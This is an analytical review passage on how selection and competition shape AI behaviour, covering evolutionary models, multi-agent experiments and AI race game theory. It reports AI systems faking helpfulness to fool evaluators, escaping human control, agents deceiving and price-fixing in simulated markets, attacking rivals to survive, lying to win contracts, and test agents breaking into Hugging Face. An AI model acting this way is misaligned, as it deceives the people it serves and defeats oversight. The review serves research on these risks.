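Harris's remedy should therefore work best where a test covers everything people care about, as when a computer checks a formal mathematical proof. No comparable test exists for whether an assistant treats strangers fairly. Developers could have people check its conduct, but the assistant could then again have an opportunity to deceive them.

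### Why a lineage might hedge

The same model of tasks and rules also gives a more hopeful result. Suppose people reward completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. Any single copy does best by always completing the task. But a lineage whose copies all do this dies out the first time people reward obeying the rule, which happens after five generations on average.

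Brennan and colleagues prove that the lineage that grows fastest in the long run sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the lineage survives whatever people reward. This is like an investor giving up some expected profit to avoid losing everything.

This requires the copies to have the same luck. If each copy had its own customer and the customers' opinions were independent, the losses would average out within the lineage, and always completing the task would be best.

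### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao use this reasoning in their main model to ask when selection favours AI systems that help people. They begin with Butler's guess, in a letter of 1863, that machines would probably treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. The model shows that dependence alone is not enough for selection to favour helpful systems.

Each copy of an AI system is either helpful, diverting a fraction *c* of the resources it could use to multiply into helping people, or self-directed, using all of them to multiply. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a shock hits every copy at once with probability *p*. Examples include a fault in shared weights or a loss of power. After a shock, copies need repair before they can multiply again. People repair a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 −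 *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The difference between the two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. The lineage's capacity to repair itself, divided by people's capacity to repair it, is *h*.

If a share *f* of the lineage's copies help people, its long-run growth rate is a constant plus

p log[(1 − s) + h + rf] + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

The first part is what survives a shock, which rises with *f*, and the second is growth in normal times, which falls with *f*. The best share is the one at which a little more helpfulness gains as much in shocks as it loses in normal times:

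pr / [(1 − s) + h + rf] = (1 − p)c / (1 − cf)

Solving for *f* gives

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

If the result is below 0, the favoured share is 0, and if it is above 1, the favoured share is 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance, which is greater when shocks are common and helping takes little from the helper. The second term lowers the result to account for repairs that people mistakenly give to self-directed copies, and the third lowers it to account for the lineage's ability to repair itself.

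As an example, let shocks occur in 2% of AI generations and let helping cost 5% of a copy's resources. The favoured shares of helpful behaviour are then:

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | No self-repair (*h* = 0) | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

At 90% accuracy, helpfulness disappears once *h* exceeds about 0.23, so selection could stop favouring help while an AI lineage still depends heavily on people. Even with no self-repair, helpfulness disappears if accuracy is below about 78%.

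If people repair all copies equally (*s* = 0.5), selection never favours helpfulness, however much the lineage depends on people. Helpful copies may make people healthier and better at running data centres, but self-directed copies and rival lineages benefit just as much without giving up anything to help.

Rewards in normal times work much better than repairs after shocks. Let *B* be the reward people give a copy they favour, as a fraction of what it would normally earn. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours complete helpfulness if

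rB ≥ c

This looks like Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of family relatedness. In the example with 90% accuracy, a reward of 6.25% would be enough to raise the favoured share from 28% to 100%.

That is encouraging, because customers already pay for AI systems that serve them. But customers mainly protect themselves, so targeting could be very accurate from their point of view and close to random from everyone else's.

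### How the insurance can lapse

In Lo and Zhao's model, the favoured share can fall because lineages can invest some of their resources in self-repair. If accuracy is 90% and helping people takes 5% of resources, each unit of resources spent on helping brings 16 times (0.8 divided by 0.05) the extra repair that people would provide to one copy they had chosen to restore. Selection favours helping people as long as a unit spent on self-repair brings less than this. If technology improves until self-repair brings more, the favoured share drops to zero at once.

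Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a limited amount of repair, each copy gets less help as the number of copies grows, so *h* rises. In the example, a lineage with an *h* of 0.05 has a favoured share of about 22%. If the AI population grows fivefold, *h* reaches 0.25 and the share falls to zero. The loss is permanent only if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks keep shrinking the population, and helpfulness may return.

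People may also stop targeting their help, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the checking, people who leave it to others do better, and selection eliminates the checkers. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it, because a few checkers can't make helpfulness advantageous.

Lo and Zhao's model is least realistic in treating checking as a trait that people inherit over generations of 25 to 30 years. In practice, companies, courts and governments do much of the checking, and a tax can make everyone contribute. Still, people can be tempted to leave the checking to others whether or not the trait is inherited.

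Some helpfulness may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao's model assumes, but does not derive, that helpful copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if more than half of AI behaviour is helpful. In the worked example, even perfect targeting makes only 40% of AI behaviour helpful.

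The human population then shrinks towards zero if AI can outgrow people without their help. If AI cannot repair itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction, because a smaller human population does fewer repairs, and shocks then shrink the AI population.

Between these extremes, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks in a version of the model where a larger human population can do more repairs. In 52% of them, helpfulness rose within ten human generations to above the level people needed. One of these runs had five shocks during the first human generation. In another run with the same starting point but only one early shock, the human population eventually declined towards zero. The early shocks helped people by slowing the growth of AI while human repair capacity caught up.

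### Penalties and the end of control

In the scenarios so far, people influence AI only by repairing or rewarding it. Lo and Zhao also consider a period in which people control deployment and can penalise systems that seem self-directed by reducing how many new copies they produce. Four types then compete: self-directed systems, genuinely helpful ones, fakers that spend resources to look helpful, and escapers that spend resources to multiply outside human control.

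In the paper's example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty evaluators impose cuts growth by between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems grow faster if the penalty is weaker, while a stronger penalty slows helpful systems too much when evaluators penalise them by mistake. At a penalty of 90%, helpful systems keep 81.9% of their potential growth on average and fakers keep 85%.

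The underlying problem is evaluators' mistakes rather than harsh penalties. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of systems, genuine helpfulness would beat faking and escape under any penalty, though only narrowly under the harshest. The model also favors fakers by assuming that faking protects them completely. Real evaluators would presumably catch some of them.

When control ends, the helpfulness it produced can disappear. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5%, shocks are rare, people repair all systems equally, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Over one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful systems to fully self-directed ones falls to about 7.7% of its starting value (0.95^50). If helpful systems made up 99% of the population at first, they would make up 88% after one human generation and 37% after two.

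If people continue to target their repairs well, the decline is slower and stops at the favoured share. In three simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, but eventually fell towards 48%, 38% and 20%. The population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach those levels. People who looked at AI soon after giving up control could therefore greatly overestimate how helpful it would be in the long run.

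Control of AI also depends on people who can manage without it. In a model in the paper's appendix, the share of people who would keep that ability equals the chance of a serious AI failure per human generation divided by the disadvantage of staying independent. If the chance were 3% and the disadvantage 30%, the share would be 10%. More reliable AI would thus leave people less able to restrain it, because fewer would have a reason to stay independent.

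Training can also undo good conduct. Brennan and colleagues find that an agent that has learned a rule from experience gradually loses the rule if developers then train the agent only on completing tasks. A complete reversal takes longer the more experience the agent has accumulated, but the agent can start breaking the rule well before then. Agents that forget old experience are more vulnerable.

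An agent that merely gives a fixed weight to following a rule has a different weakness, because a valuable enough task will eventually outweigh the rule. A built-in prohibition avoids both problems but cannot adapt if the rule turns out to be wrong. The researchers also experimented with small neural networks, but they do not claim that the same mechanisms govern commercial language models.

### What the predictions rest on

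The models differ most in who controls copying. Harris's is a breeder scenario, while Lo and Zhao's main results are closer to an ecosystem scenario, because people can only make some behaviour more profitable. The pessimistic results therefore don't support a single forecast. The trait that matters most is deceiving evaluators while people decide which systems to copy, and self-repair once people no longer make that decision.

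Neither model includes much interaction among AI systems. Harris's programs don't communicate, form coalitions, borrow code from other lineages or adjust their designs to what people do. Lo and Zhao's systems don't anticipate selection or try to influence the institutions that judge them. Both models also leave out the companies that develop and deploy AI.

The weakest assumption in the insurance argument is that copies of the same model act independently. The lineage can hedge only if some copies help people while others do not, but copies with identical weights might well all behave the same way in the same circumstances. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, in which all copies make the same choice, and find that selection then favours either always helping or never helping.

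With the earlier figures and no self-repair, the switch happens at a targeting accuracy of about 92.5%. At 90% accuracy, the favoured share of helpfulness falls from 28% to zero, while at perfect accuracy it rises from 40% to 100%. Better targeting could therefore matter even more than the original formula suggests.

No one has fitted either model to data. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4% of them. With a 20% reward, the figure was 36.4%. Without rewards, but with more frequent shocks, less burdensome helping, better targeting and a lower required share, it was 99.7%. These are percentages of invented cases, not probabilities. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain because there is no record of failures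 that disabled every copy of an AI lineage until someone restored them.

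## Do AI agents behave worse when they compete?

Experiments can test some of the assumptions in these models. One is that if developers train a system on what people liked, later versions will repeat any deception that helped win people over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive and, in most cases, more likely to mislead people or encourage harm.

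### Training to win an audience

For each product, political candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom chose between the two. El and Zou trained the model on the winning message and discarded the other. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. Both methods use a single round of selection, which acts on messages rather than on models.

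The trained models then wrote messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and the audience compared these with messages from the untrained models. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material and flagged harmful ones. The table gives results for the variant with predicted thoughts. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. The last two columns give the share of messages flagged before and after training.

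| Contest and model | Win rate | Misleading claims | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
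| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, though it still appeared in fewer than one post in 20. Llama's posts were the exception, winning more often after training even though disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter. A model can therefore become more persuasive without becoming less truthful.

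The paper's abstract is less reliable than its detailed results. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained by the simpler method and the deception figure from Llama trained by the variant. The sales figure is also a gain in win rate, not in how much customers bought.

To check their results, El and Zou told the models to stay truthful and ran the harm checks three times. People who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with 18 out of 20 for most kinds of harm, and with 16 out of 20 for encouraging harmful behaviour. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate predicted using simulated customers.

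A repeat of the experiment used an audience defined by demographic traits such as age and income instead of personality. The trained models again won more often. On average, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not rise, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So some of the harm depends on what the audience rewards.

El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would also have been useful, because training of any kind might make a model write more specific claims and therefore get more of them wrong. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, while the untrained model avoided this mistake by not mentioning it either. If training on random messages left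 honesty unchanged, the case for blaming competition would be stronger.

The simulated customers also could not check whether a pitch was true. El and Zou accept that real users may know more and punish fabrication. Their results are therefore most worrying for products whose flaws buyers discover late or never.

### Agents that can die

Other researchers have simulated worlds where losing agents die, whereas in El and Zou's contests only a losing message disappears. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they used energy every turn and died when it ran out. The agents could look for food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers did not instruct them to try to survive.

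In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. Attackers sometimes apologised to their victims first. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

The original instructions told agents that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. They think this suggests that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct and not just strategic play. But it is at least as likely that the model continues whatever story its instructions seem to begin, which is close to Marcus's description of chatbots as interactive fiction.

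The samples also seem tiny. Every attack rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Even if the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross a lethal poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed in both cases. The instructions warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", so GPT-4o may have refused because it expected to die before reaching the treasure. Instrumental convergence could therefore explain the refusals too, without a survival instinct.

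Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how hard it was to survive. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to use food for upkeep every turn. Under moderate pressure, 9–14% of their actions were attacks. Harsher conditions did not make the agents more violent. At the highest upkeep in the main experiment, 19 of 201 actions (about 9%) were attacks, compared with roughly 12 or 13% at the lowest. Trade peaked at an intermediate upkeep of five units, with 29 successful trades, compared with 11 or 12 at two units and eight at seven.

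In a separate run, agents competed for mates. Eight could propose reproduction, the other eight could accept or refuse, and there were no attacks. Pasichnyk suggests that agents saw no point in attacking potential mates. This is plausible, but the run also used a smaller grid, ended sooner and let agents do new things, such as send messages. It isn't yet clear which of these differences stopped the attacks, and this was only one run. Seven of its 19 agents died, so competition for mates didn't simply replace the struggle to survive.

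Neither study shows selection producing aggression. A behaviour produced by selection spreads because the agents that show it leave more successors, as parasites did in Tierra, whereas one evoked by instructions is present from the start and may disappear under new instructions. Masumori and Ikegami's agents could reproduce, but their offspring ran on the same model with the same general instructions, so selection had little variation to act on. Pasichnyk's competition for mates produced only three offspring, which inherited traits such as strength and speed, but the language model choosing their actions stayed the same.

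### Rivals in business

Newer models have competed in settings closer to the uses developers intend. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations in which agents, usually four at a time, ran rival vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents started with $500, paid a daily fee and could email each other. They were instructed to run a profitable business, with no mention of deception or collusion.

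The agents sent 2,583 emails, of which 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations. In one simulation, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival running on Gemini 3 Pro to align prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Collusion made up about a fifth of the misconduct. In these cases, competition led agents to try to stop competing with each other, at their customers' expense.

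About 65% of the bad emails contained false factual claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, and many of these may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could read a summary of the agent's reasoning for 131 of these emails, and they found no confirmed intent to deceive. But in 69 emails that had looked innocent, the summaries showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. The agent may have done this in more emails, since the summaries leave out part of its reasoning.

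A false claim can benefit the sender even if it is not deliberate. For example, an agent that wrongly insists it has paid may get goods for nothing. The senders could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

Li and colleagues compared 12 models' profits with and without rivals, and found that the average was $1,447 with rivals and $3,076 without. They didn't make the same comparison for honesty, so the study can't show whether agents lie more when they have rivals. Within the simulations, the odds of a bad email were 65% higher if the recipient had recently sent one to the sender. They were 58% higher when the sender was low on stock, although this link weakened when other AI models judged the emails. The researchers found no link with falling revenue, but they could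 test this on only 196 emails. More capable models were neither more nor less honest.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares competition with other financial pressures. Its seller agents received instructions describing higher platform fees, a debt crisis or a price war. In markets that combined reputation scores with a safeguard called a warrant, deception was close to zero under higher fees and debt. During a price war, it was about as common as in markets with reputation scores alone. This suggests that safeguards that work under other financial pressures may fail when rivals are undercutting a business.

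In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts from a client who couldn't see their actual abilities. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of single-round contests even though their instructions did not mention deception. When agents could revise their strategies after seeing how a contest went, their lies became more effective. With deception allowed, Qwen3-Max won 12% of contests before revising its strategy and 56% afterwards.

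Ying and colleagues found that feedback from contests can make an agent better at lying without anyone asking for that. This finding is more useful than their conclusion that deception wins when agents evolve. Each agent revised its own strategy only once and left no successors, so the agents were learning rather than undergoing natural selection. Deception was also so common at the start that it had little room to spread.

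Agents can also break rules to understand or raise a score rather than to survive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this seemed to be the main motive of the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Selection over generations

To study the effects of selection, researchers need successful agents to leave successors that resemble them. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, set this up with a game about giving. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource, and the recipient of a gift got double what the giver gave up. A population in which everyone gives does well, but each agent would do better by keeping its resources and accepting gifts from the others. The best-scoring half survived each generation and passed advice to the new agents that replaced the rest.

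Under the same selection rule, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, while those based on GPT-4o became less generous. Those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. It is unclear how much of the change came from selection, because newcomers might write more generous strategies than their predecessors even if survival were random.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis et al., 2025) used a harsher game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each per round, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then let agents using those strategies compete.

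In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models. Each run began with 12 agents, four with each attitude. The simulation repeatedly copied one agent, favouring high scorers, and removed another, until all 12 had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, each attitude would take over in a third of runs. Aggressive agents took over in 2–27% of runs, depending on the model and how Zúñiga Bolívar asked for the strategies.

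Aggression did badly because the other strategies retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents scored only about 1.1 points a round even against cooperative agents, which scored 3 with each other. But when 10% of moves were randomly reversed, aggressive agents took over more often in all 12 combinations of model and request, and in up to 40% of runs. This is probably because agents that retaliate can mistake an accident for an attack and then keep retaliating against each other.

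Better strategy writing could also help aggressors. Zúñiga Bolívar had the models criticise and rewrite their own strategies, as Willis and colleagues had done. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of aggressive takeovers from 2% to 23%. So cooperation had succeeded earlier partly because the models were poor at writing aggressive strategies, a weakness that may not last.

Willis and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results with larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where individual gain conflicts with the common good. Users copied whichever agents earned the most. Selfish agents came to dominate the larger groups in all three games, and everyone did poorly. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

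Group size probably matters because a selfish agent is harder to identify and retaliate against in a large group than in a pair. Contributors also get back less of what they put in as the group grows. If members pay into a common pot that doubles and is then shared equally, a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only 2% in a group of 100. The study assumed that users care only about an agent's earnings. It left out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, which would slow the spread of selfish agents.

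The agents in these games cooperate with other AI agents. The vending-machine agents were also cooperating with each other when they proposed fixing prices. Selecting for cooperative agents therefore helps people only if people share in the benefits, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with each other while leaving people out.

The clearest evidence that selection can make AI agents worse comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions involving five-digit multiplication for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. The agents didn't know how the market paid them, received no feedback and remembered nothing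 between rounds, so they could not have schemed to do better.

Agents earned 100 units of money for each answer. One market also fined them 500 for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fine but charged agents 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

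Selection for short answers also lowered accuracy, although nobody had selected for wrong answers. The model usually gets hard sums right by writing out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. The correlation between an agent's accuracy and the number of tokens it used was 0.82. Selection for capability could similarly reduce controllability if capable systems are harder to control.

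A third version of the experiment replaced agents at random, making it possible to distinguish the effects of selection from those of rewriting. Accuracy in this version rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs the increase could be due to chance. In terms of the Price equation, rewriting seems to have raised accuracy, while selection in the token market lowered it by more. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

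The token market was so extreme that an agent using the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. To break even, it had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer, which probably left too little room to work through the sum. A market that charged less, or paid only for correct answers, might have favoured agents that were both brief and accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and did not test a market that both paid for accuracy and charged for tokens.

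Still, none of these agents was trying to get ahead. The ones that spread behaved selfishly only in the sense that they took payment for useless answers. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time. They would be slower to abandon an agent that saved money by skipping checks on a legal document or a medical summary, because they might never find out which checks it had skipped.

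## Why would a race make developers accept less safe AI?

Safety checks take time, so a developer whose AI runs every check may finish behind a rival that skips them. Suppose two developers are racing for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. A fast winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize.

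If both developers are careful, each can expect 50. If only one goes fast, it can expect 72 (0.9 × 0.8 × 100) and the careful one can expect 10. If both go fast, each can expect 40. Going fast is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both go fast and can expect 40 instead of 50.

A disaster might harm both sides as well as destroy the prize. The last two columns of the table show what a developer can expect if each side also loses 200 in a disaster, whoever causes it.

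| Developer's choice | Careful rival | Fast rival | Careful rival, disaster costs 200 | Fast rival, disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 10 | 50 | −26 |
| Fast | 72 | 40 | 36 | 0 |

Mutual care is now stable, because a developer that speeds up against a careful rival gets 36 instead of 50. It becomes stable when a disaster reduces each side's payoff by about 122. At that point, the expected loss from the 18% chance of disaster (0.9 × 0.2) cancels the 22 that a developer would otherwise gain by speeding up.

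However, mutual racing is stable too. A developer that turns careful while its rival stays fast lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 18%, and it gives up most of its chance of winning. The loss from a disaster would have to exceed 1,500 to make care worthwhile against a fast rival. In between, each developer does best by matching the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If the loss is 200, care is worthwhile only if a developer thinks its rival is at least 65% likely to be careful.

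*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about a pause in which nobody builds the AI. If winning is worth *W* and disaster does harm *D*, a mutual pause is stable once the probability of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. A commenter pointed out that leaders may value winning more than this, since some may hope that AI will save them from dying of old age.

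### Rivals, enmity and information

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). It has any number of teams, each with a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others.

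Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. With many rivals, a team probably won't win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

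The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with *μ* set at 2, which makes the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams count for twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
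| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

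Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that extra firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning applies in the two-developer example. If a disaster means a loss of 300 for each developer, each can expect −20 when both race, but −44 if it alone becomes careful.

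In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In pacing, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or pace, as in the two-developer example.

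Racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI does. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy because teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close tempts them to take more risk. If teams can react to each other, they need to see a rival's sprint to answer it. Repeated choices are probably more realistic, since AI companies release new models every few months.

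### When enforcing caution helps

Caution can also delay something useful, so forcing it on everyone may not be an improvement. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine this in *To regulate or not* with a model in which careless developers work *s* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. The model is evolutionary because developers tend to copy whoever does best, but it describes the spread of developers' habits rather than traits of AI systems.

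Suppose the prize is near and so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Let each of two careful developers get a payoff of 1 per unit of time. Two careless ones get *s*(1 − *p*) each, since they finish sooner but may lose everything. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize and gets 2*s*(1 − *p*), while the careful one gets nothing. Developers are better off if all of them are careful when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), or

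p > 1 − 1/s

Care spreads by imitation only if it does better against an even mix of both types. This requires 1 to exceed 3*s*(1 − *p*), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better if developers were careful, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation that enforces care does harm, because developers lose more from the delay than they would from the setbacks.

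When the prize is distant, developers depend on income from their current products, which they lose whenever someone catches them being careless. They may then be more careful than is good for them as a group, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in this case. In both cases, having more teams widens the range in which self-interest conflicts with the common interest.

But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out everyone else. If a setback harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, the lower threshold would drop from 33% to about 17%. The threshold would be far lower for a disaster that could kill people outside the race.

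Fernández Domingos and Han later tested a similar race on 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned tests found no effect. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

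In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Among players who had just played safe, those who were behind took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead took, if anything, more risks. People seem to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, as developers would in a stag hunt. But the players were in a laboratory game and risked only their own winnings.

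### How much does racing speed things up?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how a race between three laboratories affects the risk of catastrophe. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this estimate, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

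Developers race because a faster laboratory has better odds of winning the prize and bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' stakes too. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partway. Even if every laboratory racing at full speed put 25% of its computing power into safety, about what Hinton recommended, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

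Gan acknowledges that these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition in the model until its laboratories raced at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real laboratories are racing this hard.

### What states add

A government can make all the developers in its territory equally careful, so that none loses ground to another, but no authority can do the same to rival governments. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

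The race between states makes it harder to restrain companies, because a rule that binds only domestic firms may help foreign ones. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), critics of AI regulation already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

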